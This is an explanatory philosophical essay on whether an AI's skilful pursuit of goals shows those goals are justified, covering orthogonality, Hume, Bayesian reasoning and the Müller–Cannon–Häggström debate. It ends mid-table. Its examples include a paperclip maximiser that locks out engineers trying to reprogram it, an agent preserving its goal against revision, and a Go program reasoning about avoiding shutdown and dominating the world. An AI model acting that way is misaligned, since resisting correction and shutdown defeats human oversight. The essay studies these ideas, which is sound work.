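# Whether the goal-directed behaviour of AI systems reveals which values are justified

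## What it would mean for behaviour to reveal a justified value

Many AI systems are goal-directed, meaning that they select actions because those actions tend to bring about a particular outcome, called the system's objective. A chess program's objective is to win, and it can play better than any human without evaluating whether winning is worthwhile. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a system's pursuit of an objective, or its skill in pursuing it, could be evidence that the objective is worth pursuing.

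Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, point out that an actual chess program optimises its play while knowing nothing about the rest of the world, or even what the pieces look like. Unlike the program, they argue, an adult playing against a young child can decide that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it, and so let the child win, or can stop playing because something more important has come up.

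In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a second, imaginary agent, a superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) whose only goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. Well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing its goals, and it turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It resists any attempt to alter its goal. Unlike the chess program, this paperclip maximiser could presumably understand the question of whether paperclips are worth making, and might study human ethics closely to predict what humans will do. But an answer would influence its actions only insofar as that answer affected the number of paperclips. Both machines are fixed-objective agents, meaning that they take their objective as given and never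 evaluate whether it is justified.

### Goals, means and the expected-utility rule

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. For the paperclip maximiser, making paperclips is the final goal and acquiring steel is an instrumental one. It would stop seeking steel if another metal made cheaper paperclips. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, notes that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more, but usually has reason to keep its final goals as they are. So an agent with a fixed final goal can change many of its instrumental goals, and from outside this can look as if it is rethinking its final goal.

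The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines someone as instrumentally rational so far as she adopts suitable means to her ends. It borrows a case of failure from the philosopher John Broome: a man intends to live, and knows that his hotel is on fire and that the open window is his only way out, yet he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. There is nothing wrong with his end, but he doesn't take the means to it. Ends-rationality is the capacity to choose or revise one's ends in response to reasons for and against them. Derek Parfit gave the standard example, a man who cares about his future pains as anyone does, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would always choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on another day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that,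 and observes only that such a man could still be superb at planning. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly this instrumental skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and much of the later dispute is about whether the word should cover more.

Expected utility theory is, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. It needs a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it, and a probability for each outcome under each available act. For every act the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results:

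$$EU(a) = \sum_i P(o_i \mid a)\, U(o_i)$$

Here $a$ is an act, the $o_i$ are its possible outcomes, $P$ is probability and $U$ is utility. The agent picks the act with the largest sum.

Suppose the paperclip maximiser must build one of two factories. The reliable design will certainly produce 1 million paperclips, while the experimental one has an even chance of producing 3 million or none. If utility is the number of paperclips in millions, the reliable factory scores 1 and the experimental one scores 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, so the machine builds the experimental one. A machine that minimises paperclips, counting each million as −1, would score the same factories −1 and −1.5 and build the reliable one. Both machines use the same probabilities and calculate correctly. The rule of maximising expected utility gives no reason to prefer either machine's values, because the utilities are an input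 to it.

The utilities come from the agent's own preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff, then find the lottery between those two cities that the traveller likes exactly as much as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. If we had assigned 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok's utility would be 4. Because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, no option has an absolute utility, and without further assumptions we cannot compare one agent's numbers with another's. If a machine assigns a trillion to its favourite outcome and a person assigns ten to theirs, the numbers don't show that the machine cares more or that its outcome is better.

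The theory does rule out some sets of preferences. An agent that prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to get A back, ending where it began but poorer. The theory therefore requires coherent preferences, but a paperclip maximiser has these, since it always prefers more paperclips to fewer. Müller and Cannon also cite a remark by the philosopher O. B. Vassend that nothing in the formal theory prevents an agent from updating its utility function and leaving its probabilities unchanged. AI designers have usually given a system an objective that stays fixed however good it becomes at reaching it, but this is a design choice, which the theory does not require.

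### Four things an observer might learn

An observer who watched the paperclip maximiser for a year would see it buy steel and computers, build factories, and lock out the engineers who tried to reprogram it.

The observer might want to know which values the machine has. By the end of the year, paperclips fill every warehouse and the machine has sold none, so it is reasonable to guess that the machine values paperclips. That guess would have had little support in January, when the machine was only buying steel and computers, because a machine with quite different final goals might have done the same.

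How well the machine pursues its values is a separate question. An observer can measure how many paperclips it makes per tonne of steel, or how quickly it gets round an obstacle, but has to establish what it is aiming at before judging its performance. A machine that makes very few paperclips may be bad at maximising them, or good at maximising something else.

The paperclip maximiser's behaviour also shows what pursuing its objective leads to, which is factories where there used to be farms and cities. Such consequences matter to anyone judging the objective, and some become apparent only when a capable agent pursues it all the way. Bostrom worried in 2003 about a subtler case, in which a superintelligence creates a world that people now judge desirable but that turns out to be a false utopia, lacking things essential to human flourishing. The people in that world would learn something about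 one of their own values, but only because they had some reason to care about what was missing. The paperclip maximiser, with no such reason, could judge its planet of factories a great improvement.

The observer may know that the machine values paperclips above all else, that it is very good at making them, and that the result is a dead planet. To conclude anything from this about whether the value is justified, that is, whether paperclips are worth pursuing above all else, she needs a further premise that connects what an agent does with reasons for wanting what it wants.

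### What "justified" means

A justified value, in the sense used here, is one that there is good reason to hold. A value can be held, and its origin explained, without being justified. For example, a programmer's mistake could explain why a machine values paperclips without being a reason to value them. Nor is a value justified by being widely held. Bostrom notes that copying an artificial mind costs almost nothing once the first exists, so a paperclip maximiser with enough hardware could quickly make its goal the most widely held on Earth. Success in achieving a goal seems more impressive than popularity, but anyone who thinks it justifies the goal has to say why.

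Coherence is also easy to mistake for justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. If he intends to press the button, his attitudes are fully coherent. Whether he *ought* to intend it depends on one's theory of reasons. According to a value-based theory, the ends he has reason to pursue depend on what is valuable independently of his desires, so presumably he ought not. If his reasons instead come from what he now most strongly desires for its own sake, as a desire-based theory holds, the uncomfortable result is that he ought to.

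If "good" just meant "what a highly intelligent agent would pursue", such an agent's behaviour would by definition reveal what is good. G. E. Moore argued against definitions of this type in 1903. A competent speaker can accept that a thing has a natural property, such as being pleasant, and still sensibly ask whether it is good, whereas nobody who understands the word "triangle" wonders whether triangles have three sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) records the modern reply that people could also sensibly wonder whether water was H2O, even though it is. So Moore's test does not prove that goodness and some property of behaviour are distinct, but anyone who identifies the two still needs to argue for it, as the chemists did for water.

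### How the question changes with the view of morality

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and whether any are true. Metaethical views disagree about what makes a value justified, if anything does, and so about what behaviour would have to reveal.

Moral realism, as the term is used here, is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. (Some philosophers use it more loosely, for the view that moral claims are meant to state facts and some of them do.) If realism is true, there may be a fact about whether a universe of paperclips is worth having. An agent's behaviour could be evidence about that fact if the agent's values were sensitive to it, but realism does not guarantee that they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* remarks that facts independent of anyone's mind are precisely the facts that everyone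 can get wrong. A superintelligence could therefore get them wrong too.

For a relativist, a moral claim is true or false only relative to some individual or group, so the question "Is this value justified?" is incomplete until someone says relative to whom. The machine's behaviour may be informative if the relevant standard is its own, but if the standard belongs to the society that built it, we would need to look at that society instead. Müller and Cannon discuss a more extreme view, also called relativism, on which any goal is as good as any other and reflecting on goals is therefore impossible. They point out that, on this view, people who warn about paperclip maximisers would have to add that the outcome is bad only according to their own ethics, and that nobody can even discuss whether the machine's ethics is worse.

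Error theory holds that moral claims aim at the truth but that none of them is true. If the theory is right, there is no morally justified value for behaviour to reveal, and the claim that paperclips are morally worth making is also untrue. An error theory confined to morality leaves open whether there are other kinds of reasons, such as the machine's reason to buy steel. Non-cognitivists deny that moral judgments aim at truth at all and take them to express attitudes such as disapproval.

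Finally, one may think that values are justified only relative to an agent's own outlook, a view the desire-based theory leads to. This is a claim about reasons, and one can hold it without being a relativist about moral truth. It makes behaviour far more informative, because learning what the paperclip maximiser most deeply wants would tell us most of what it has reason to do. But an agent's behaviour can still differ from what it has reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a man who wants health above everything but lights a cigarette out of habit. On this theory, he has reason not to smoke, despite what his behaviour suggests. Even if the machine has reason to make paperclips, it does not follow that anyone else has a reason to help.

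Moral internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings a reason or motive to do it. If internalism is true, a machine that sincerely judged it right to spare humanity would have some reason or motive to do so. Opponents of internalism think a machine could make that judgment without being motivated to act on it.

### Four positions

Four answers to the question have defenders:

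- Behaviour is silent about merit, because an agent could in principle combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
- Real intelligence includes evaluating one's own goals, so what a truly intelligent agent went on pursuing after reflection would be some evidence about what is worth pursuing.
- Pursuing a goal gives it some standing, since the fact that an agent wants or wills something is itself a reason in its favour.
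- Whatever wins, or whatever most agents seek, is thereby vindicated.

People who think behaviour reveals nothing about which values are justified disagree less than it may seem with those who expect a truly intelligent agent to evaluate its goals. Both accept that a fixed-objective agent's behaviour doesn't show whether its objective is worthwhile. A chess program's skill, for example, is no evidence that chess matters. Even Müller and Cannon, who reject the orthogonality thesis for general intelligence, accept it for purely instrumental intelligence. The two sides disagree about whether a highly intelligent agent would still have a fixed objective.

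## The view that pursuing a goal well says nothing about its merit

### Hume on desire and on "ought"

The case for this view goes back to David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume divided reasoning into two kinds, one about relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and the other about causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt, so the arithmetic influences him only because it helps him work out what his money will do. Learning that one thing causes another moves us only if we already care about one of them. Someone indifferent to both rain and crops will do nothing on learning that rain makes crops grow. Hume inferred that reason alone cannot start an action. It cannot prevent one either, because holding back a desire takes an opposing impulse, which reason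 alone cannot produce. He concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", by which he meant desires as well as emotions.

Hume also argued that a passion can't be false, as a belief can, because it doesn't represent the world as being a certain way. His anger, he thought, no more referred to anything else than his thirst or his height did, so it could not contradict the truth. This is hard to accept about anger, since people are usually angry about something, but it is more plausible about a bare desire for an outcome. We call a desire unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when we choose means that won't satisfy it, and in both cases Hume located the mistake in the belief. If there is no such mistake, he thought, reason can neither justify nor condemn the desire, even if someone would rather see the whole world destroyed than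 have a finger scratched.

When people seem to reason their way out of a goal, the goal they lose may be only an instrumental one. Hume's example was a man who wants a fruit because he thinks it delicious. He stops wanting it as soon as someone convinces him that it isn't, but he still wants delicious things.

In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a later section of the *Treatise*, Hume complained that writers on morality move without notice from statements about what *is* the case to statements about what *ought* to be. He thought that since "ought" expresses something new, they owed an explanation of how it could follow from statements about what is. No record of what the paperclip maximiser does, however long, entails that anyone ought to make paperclips.

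Evidence can support a conclusion without entailing it. If a doctor gives a drug to her own child, that is some reason to think the drug works, though it doesn't prove it. So even with Hume's remark about "is" and "ought", a defender of this view must still show that a machine's skilful pursuit of an objective doesn't even make the objective *more likely* to be justified.

### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

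Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. One of the most intelligent possible agents might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allowed for some exceptions, such as a very simple system that may lack the memory for a complicated goal, or an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long.

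Hume's theory answers one objection to the thesis, that a sufficiently intelligent agent would acquire moral beliefs and be motivated by them. Bostrom thought the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate by themselves. The agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produced. It might also be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Or its design might be so alien that it had nothing like human beliefs and desires, in which case a theory about how these interact would not apply to it.

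The thesis is also compatible with moral realism. Suppose there are objective moral facts, and that anyone who fully understands them will inevitably act on them. Bostrom argued that an agent could still be superb at planning while lacking some other faculty that full understanding requires.

The mathematician Olle Häggström has objected that moral realism, moral internalism and the claim that moral truths are knowable jointly imply that a superintelligence would be moral. It would know the moral truths, and judging an act right would motivate it. Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, notes that these premises are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 65% of the specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism, while 41% favoured internalism and 45% opposed it. Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, not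 about what moral knowledge will cause an agent to do. A strict internalist can agree that some professors write excellent papers on ethics and have no inclination to behave well, but will deny that they sincerely judge anything to be wrong. A superintelligence might likewise announce that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Dung remarks that it "is not comforting" for the internalist to conclude that the superintelligence didn't mean what it said.

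Both replies assume that an agent can lack whatever makes moral facts motivating without being worse at planning. If the two always occurred together, any intelligent agent would also be morally motivated.

### Armstrong's defence

In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong argued that skill and goals can vary independently. He conceded that Bostrom's thesis is false if taken literally. An agent can't remain highly efficient while successfully pursuing the goal of being much less efficient. Nor could an agent function if it took twenty years each time it checked what its goal was. Armstrong therefore defended a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is not unmanageably complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

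Armstrong started with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal we connect to it. No computer could carry out AIXI's calculations, but we can imagine setting it to design a machine that could exist and that would pursue some goal G as effectively as possible. Anyone who thinks that no capable machine could have goal G has to accept that AIXI would fail, and that a human society with enormous resources, a million years and a strong motive to build the machine would fail too. They also have to accept that no training or evolutionary pressure could ever produce such a machine, and that a wealthy society that badly wanted G could not bring it about, since a society is also a system that pursues goals. Armstrong thought this last claim contradicted everything we know about human nature.

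One could object that people do strange things mostly as a means to something ordinary. A man with a gun to his head may use great ingenuity to fill a warehouse with paperclips, but his final goal is to stay alive. Armstrong answered by combining the gunman and the victim in one machine. A simple monitor counts paperclips and punishes the rest of the system when the count is too low. The rest of the system, whose only goal is to avoid punishment, works out how to get more paperclips. The machine as a whole then pursues paperclips as intelligently as the man did.

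He used a similar construction for superintelligence. In this literature, an oracle is a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if someone took a certain action. An ordinary machine with the goal of making paperclips could ask an oracle which of the machine's possible actions would lead to the most paperclips, and then take that action. The combined system would be a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, so anyone who thinks such a thing impossible must also think oracles impossible. That position is awkward, because any superintelligence has to be able to predict the consequences of its actions, and it would be odd if this ability vanished whenever someone used it for the wrong goal.

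These arguments work best against the view that all superintelligences would converge on a few goals. Armstrong admitted that they are weaker against the modest view that superintelligences could not have *some* kinds of goal, and he did not claim to have proved his thesis for machines that people could build. He also noted that wording affects how plausible convergence sounds. It sounds plausible that all rational beings would come to share a morality, but ridiculous that all "superefficient algorithms" would end up doing the same task. He quoted an online commentator who asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

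### The substitution argument

Bostrom and Armstrong were mainly concerned with what superintelligent machines might do. One can use the same separation of skill from goals to argue that skill in pursuing a goal is no evidence about the goal's merit.

Suppose a planner has to decide where to send a shipment of vaccine. It has forecast the outcome of each choice, and we can give it any of three utility functions: U is the number of infections prevented, −U is the negative of that number, and V is the profit on the sale in thousands of dollars.

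| Destination | U | −U | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port | 900 | −900 | 20 |
| Capital | 700 | −700 | 50 |
| Villages | 200 | −200 | 5 |

With U installed, the planner picks the port, which has the highest number in that column. With V it picks the capital. With −U it picks the villages, where the vaccine will do the least good, and it relies on exactly the same knowledge of how the disease spreads. The argument then runs as follows:

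1. The planner consists of a model that predicts the outcome of each act, a procedure that finds the act with the highest expected utility, and a utility function.
2. The model and the procedure stay the same whichever utility function we install.
3. The planner's skill lies in the model and the procedure, so it is equally skilled at maximising U, V and −U.
4. If its skill at maximising U were evidence that U is worth maximising, its equal skill at maximising −U would be equally good evidence that −U is.
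5. U and −U rank every pair of outcomes in opposite orders, so they can't both be the right ranking (unless all the outcomes are equally good).
6. The planner's skill therefore gives no reason to favour U over −U.

The argument concerns skill rather than success, because some goals are harder to achieve than others. A navigation program can quickly find the shortest route between two towns, but no known method can find the longest route that never visits the same junction twice on a large map. A program that is good at finding short routes may therefore be bad at finding long ones. This difference comes from the mathematics of road networks and is not evidence of which kind of route is better.

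Step 2 is the questionable one. Armstrong remarked that the orthogonality thesis is trivially true of a machine whose utility function is written as a separate component, since programmers can swap that component for another. Humans and neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting many internal connections) have no such component. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that knowledge and values develop together in evolved creatures, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, whereas classical decision theory assumes that the two are independent. The paper concludes that paperclip scenarios are highly unrealistic.

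An agent's skills may depend on its goals, in which case we can't always replace the goals and leave the skills intact. But this wouldn't show that the goals are justified. A tick is very good at detecting passing mammals because it needs their blood, and this close connection between its needs and its abilities is no reason to let it have the blood.

Armstrong also described a way to get opposed goals without swapping components. He imagined an "anti-agent" whose only goal is to frustrate one particular agent's plans. Vengeful people already come close to this. To frustrate a good planner, an anti-agent would need about as much skill as the planner, and the two can't both be pursuing what is best.

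### The argument in terms of probability

We can restate all this with Bayes's theorem, which tells us how much a piece of evidence should change an opinion. Imagine that a hiker comes across a machine beside a remote lake. It adds crushed limestone to the water, and it is extremely good at keeping the acidity at one particular level. She has no idea whether this is worth doing. Let J be the claim that the machine's objective is justified, and B the behaviour she observes. Then

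$$\frac{P(J \mid B)}{P(\neg J \mid B)} = \frac{P(B \mid J)}{P(B \mid \neg J)} \times \frac{P(J)}{P(\neg J)}$$

The last fraction gives the odds on J before she saw the machine. The fraction before it is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the behaviour if the objective is justified divided by its probability if the objective isn't. The behaviour supports J if this ratio is above 1 and counts against J if it is below 1.

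The behaviour has two parts. Somebody or something gave the machine this objective (S), and the machine pursues it skilfully (K). So we can split the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(B \mid J)}{P(B \mid \neg J)} = \frac{P(S \mid J)}{P(S \mid \neg J)} \times \frac{P(K \mid S, J)}{P(K \mid S, \neg J)}$$

Suppose first that a prankster wrote a thousand objectives on slips of paper, drew one at random and programmed the machine to pursue it. He was just as likely to draw this slip whether or not the lake needed limestone, so the ratio for S is 1. Once the machine had its objective, its skill depended on its sensors and software, so the ratio for K is also 1. If the hiker first thought there was a one in five chance that the objective was justified, she should still think so after watching the machine for a year.

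Now suppose an ecologist chose the objective after studying the lake for months, and was three times as likely to choose it if it was justified as if it wasn't. The ratio for S is now 3, so the hiker's odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. The ratio for K is still 1, so all the hiker's new evidence about the objective comes from the ecologist's judgment. The hiker could have raised her estimate to 43% on hearing about the ecologist, before anyone switched the machine on, and would have had no reason to lower it if the machine had then controlled acidity badly.

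The choice of an objective can also be evidence that it is not justified. If a saboteur picked it to kill the fish, the ratio for S is below 1. Skill is sometimes correlated with merit, for example because a funding committee buys better equipment for the projects it thinks most worthwhile. K then favours J, but again only because of someone's judgment, here the committee's.

The ratio of 1 rests on two assumptions. The first is that pursuing an objective does not itself help to justify it, which people who hold a desire-based theory of reasons would dispute. The second is that the machine did not choose its objective by assessing the reasons for it. If it did, it would be in the ecologist's position, and its judgment might be some evidence of the objective's merit. Müller and Cannon expect a generally intelligent machine to be able to assess such reasons.

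### Why the machine's indifference is no evidence against morality

Suppose designers give a machine far more intelligent than any human the goal of making paperclips, without considering any moral facts. The machine will be indifferent to morality whether or not there are such facts, so the likelihood ratio is again 1, and its indifference is not evidence that there are no moral facts.

Hume made a related point against philosophers who thought that reason discovers right and wrong. They might explain the innocence of animals by saying that animals don't have enough reason to see that an act is wrong. Hume replied that, on their own theory, the wrongness must exist before reason can perceive it, so an animal's lack of reason "can never hinder these duties from existing". He took this as an objection to the theory, since it would make animals subject to the same duties as people. A few pages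 earlier, he had also written that it is "one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it". A realist can similarly say that moral facts exist whether the paperclip maximiser fails to perceive them or perceives them and doesn't care.

If a superintelligence were indifferent to morality, moral realists who had predicted that every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover the moral truth and act on it would have to give up that prediction. They could still be right about realism, because the prediction also depends on claims about knowledge, motivation and intelligence, one of which could be false. Likewise, a superintelligence that behaved morally because its designers had trained it to would be no evidence for realism.

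### Possible goals and probable goals

Bostrom's thesis is a claim about what is possible. He added in a footnote that it doesn't imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence some arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a similarly cautious version of the thesis, on which training a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. The claim that trained systems are *likely* to have arbitrary goals is much bolder. Armstrong thought that the thesis is mainly a warning to designers that intelligence is not enough to ensure good goals. Designers will be using specific methods and aiming at a small part of the range of possible goals.

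The mere possibility of a highly capable machine with terrible objectives doesn't make the likelihood ratio equal to 1, so capability can still be evidence of merit. An experienced doctor can misdiagnose a patient, but her diagnosis is still evidence. If 95% of highly capable machines had justified objectives and only half of the incapable ones did, capability would be a good sign, even though capable machines with terrible objectives would still be possible. So the orthogonality thesis, even if it is true, doesn't establish that behaviour provides no evidence of merit. Whether it does depends on how machines actually come to have their objectives.

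Many current AI systems learn at least partly by reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores the system's behaviour and the system gradually comes to behave in ways that score higher. Language models such as chatbots first learn to predict text, and most then go through a stage of reinforcement learning. Dung observes that developers can use almost any reward function. They can train even a large and sophisticated model to maximise something as simple as a video game score, and systems also become very good at maximising scores that fail to capture what their designers wanted. If the reward function fixes a system's final goal, then goal and skill are independent in these systems. Dung argues that refuting the orthogonality thesis would require showing that an agent must have certain final goals to have or learn certain abilities.

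He concedes several limits. Rewards must not be too sparse, because a system that almost never receives one has little to learn from. Nobody knows whether a wide variety of reward functions could produce a system able to carry out a wide range of complex real-world tasks, as a superintelligence would have to. If only some of them could, then being that capable would restrict which goals a system could have. It is also unclear how far the argument extends beyond reinforcement learning, because the final goal of a system trained in another way is harder to identify. Some philosophers doubt that systems trained only to reproduce examples have goals at all.

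Dung's observation supports step 3 of the substitution argument, that a planner can be equally skilled at maximising different things. It doesn't show that developers pick reward functions at random. They normally pick them for a reason, as the ecologist did. How much we can learn about the objective from their choice depends on how carefully they made it.

### What people infer from a capable machine

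In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), Simon Myers and Jim Everett investigated whether people expect intelligent machines to be moral, not whether more intelligent machines actually behave better. Across nine studies, they gave 3,895 participants, mainly British, descriptions of AI systems (and, in most of the later studies, humans) and asked what those agents would be like.

In a study by Myers and Everett, participants read that experts had rated either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom as very high or very low in intelligence. The researchers told them to understand intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent was working towards, which is close to Bostrom's definition. Participants gave the more intelligent agents higher ratings for both moral competence, such as knowledge of moral norms, and moral motivation, such as concern to avoid harm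 and help others. Of the variation that other factors in the study did not explain, intelligence accounted for about 50% in the competence ratings and 16% in the motivation ratings.

In another study, participants read about an agent with low intelligence and then learned that a scientific breakthrough had made it superintelligent. They then thought it was more strongly motivated to behave morally, with an increase of 1.07 standard deviations for the AI and 0.56 for Tom. When Myers and Everett asked another group directly what such a breakthrough would change, people expected the AI to become more moral and trustworthy, but also more dangerous.

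It is reasonable to expect a more intelligent machine to know more about moral norms, but the orthogonality thesis gives no reason to expect it to care more about them. The participants still expected it to care more. They read short stories about imaginary agents, so the results may not show how people would judge a machine they had used for months.

Myers and Everett acknowledge that, among AI systems now in use, the more capable ones tend to agree better with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to training that developers add for that purpose, and say that a highly capable model without it does not show the same agreement. Someone who infers good motives from intelligence alone may therefore be roughly right about today's systems, but would be wrong about a capable model whose developers had left that training out. Myers and Everett doubt that participants simply assumed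 responsible developers would have made OmegaAI behave well, because the only change in the story was a breakthrough in intelligence, and because people drew the same inference about Tom, who has no developers.

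## The view that a truly intelligent agent would evaluate its goals

Some philosophers think the expectation that a very intelligent machine would have better goals is partly right. Müller and Cannon claim that a machine whose intelligence really exceeded ours could ask, as people do, whether a goal is worth pursuing. They see no reason to assume that it would never ask or that the answer would make no difference. They do not claim that such a machine would automatically be good.

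### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

Müller and Cannon criticise a well-known argument that AI threatens human survival. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is the orthogonality thesis. If both are true, people could lose control of a machine whose goals are incompatible with their survival.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only because they think "intelligence" means something different in each. People who predict that machines will escape human control mean *general* intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities and more, while people who say that intelligence can be combined with any goal mean *instrumental* intelligence, the skill at means-ends reasoning that Bostrom had in mind. The argument fails if the word changes meaning between the premises, so anyone who wants to defend it has to choose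 a single meaning.

If "intelligence" means general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis implies that an agent with every human mental ability could have more or less any goal. But people reflect on their goals, especially when two conflict, and sometimes they change their minds. Müller and Cannon think that even someone brought up to care only about paperclips could come to see that there was more to life. They also point out that philosophers usually hold people responsible for an action only if they could have responded to reasons for and against it. Defenders of the thesis would need a new argument to show that a superintelligence lacks an ability we expect of any responsible adult.

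If we choose instrumental intelligence instead, it is no longer clear why the machine would be dangerous. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, plays both far better than any human but threatens nobody, because it deals only with the board. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro imagined a chess machine that works out that more computing power and a secure electricity supply would improve its play, and sets out to get them. Müller and Cannon argue that such a machine would have to widen its "frame", the range of things it treats as relevant. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They ask why a machine that can widen its frame from the chessboard to the power grid would not also widen it to include the goal itself.

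The general who gives up a battle to win the war is too weak an example to support this view, because she revises an instrumental goal and keeps her final one. Omohundro's chess machine does the same when it turns from chess moves to its electricity supply. A general who asked whether her side deserved to win would be a better example, but many excellent generals have never asked that.

### The improved Go program

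Müller and Cannon also imagine AlphaGo+++, a massively improved version of the Go program AlphaGo that is superintelligent in the instrumental sense. They list four thoughts that people who warn about superintelligence expect such a machine to have, and ten that the same people apparently expect it never to have. Here are eight of the fourteen, in shortened form:

| Supposedly accessible to the program | Supposedly inaccessible to it |
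|---|---|
| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent to lose. | It is more honourable to win by playing better than by bribery. |
| I can't win if someone turns me off. | Some things matter more than my winning at Go. |
| Dominating the world would improve my chances. | Dominating the world may cause suffering and violate rights. |
| Killing all humans would improve my chances. | Killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. |

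Proponents of this view think it is arbitrary to draw a line between reasoning about how to achieve a goal and reasoning about whether the goal is worthwhile. They argue that a machine that can realise that bank robbery is relevant to Go should also be able to realise that it is relevant to ask whether Go is worth playing.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that "accessible" is ambiguous. It can mean that the machine can consider a thought, or that it can also conclude that the thought is true. A superintelligence can consider anything a human can, so every thought in the table is accessible to it in the first sense. But it would not necessarily accept them all, because intelligence also helps an agent reject falsehoods, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese.

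Häggström then argues that, from the program's point of view, it is false that killing all humans has negative utility. To an agent that cares only about winning at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so killing everyone has zero utility if the number of wins stays the same.

Müller and Cannon presumably meant that killing everyone is bad, regardless of what the program wants. Häggström considers this reading too. If we define "negative utility" as more violations of the Ten Commandments, or as less pleasure and more suffering in the world, the program could easily agree that killing everyone has negative utility and do it anyway, because it doesn't care about the Commandments or about pleasure and suffering.

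Some of the thoughts in the right-hand column are at least partly predictions. For example, a machine planning to dominate the world would need to predict that doing so may cause suffering, if only because suffering people fight back. A defender of the orthogonality thesis can accept that the program could have every thought in the table and claim only that some of them won't change what it does. This distinction is principled, since the program acts on whatever affects its chances of winning at Go. But it requires that a machine could fully understand that killing everyone is bad and be unmoved, and Müller and Cannon doubt this is possible.

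### Häggström's four cases

Müller and Cannon mention four ways in which reflection might fail to change a superintelligence's behaviour. They reject all four because humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Häggström considers each of the four separately.

- It can't reflect on its final goal. Häggström rules this out, because a superintelligence by definition exceeds humans in every domain of interest, including ethical reasoning.
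- It can reflect on its final goal but doesn't. He leaves this open. Humans seem to step back and consider their lives more than other animals do, and by "extrapolating wildly" one might expect a superintelligence to do so even more. It may simply depend on how people design the machine.
- It reflects but never revises its final goal. He thinks this is nearly right, with exceptions in some unusual situations.
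- It revises its goal but doesn't act on the new one. He rules this out too, because AI researchers use "goal" to mean whatever a system acts to achieve.

Häggström agrees with Müller and Cannon that a superintelligence could think about its final goal as well as any philosopher could, but he denies that doing so would normally lead it to change that goal.

### Why a machine would keep its goal

If something prompted the paperclip maximiser to wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it would need a standard for comparing the two. Because it hasn't changed its goal yet, it would judge them by which would lead to more paperclips, and that is usually the goal it already has. This is the argument for goal preservation, in which an agent keeps its final goal because changing it would make that goal less likely to be achieved. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*,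 a commentary on the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, puts the argument in terms of utility functions. An agent that cares only about maximising its function will never choose an action that it can foresee would alter the function.

This depends on how the agent scores the future. Suppose the machine will make 10 paperclips today whatever it decides. If it keeps its goal it will make another 10 tomorrow, and if it switches its goal to cakes it will bake 500 tomorrow instead. Its decision depends on which of these scoring rules it uses:

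| Scoring rule | Keep paperclips | Switch to cakes |
|---|---|---|
| Count today's paperclips only | 10 | 10 |
| Count paperclips on both days | 20 | 10 |
| Score each day by the goal it will have that day | 20 | 510 |

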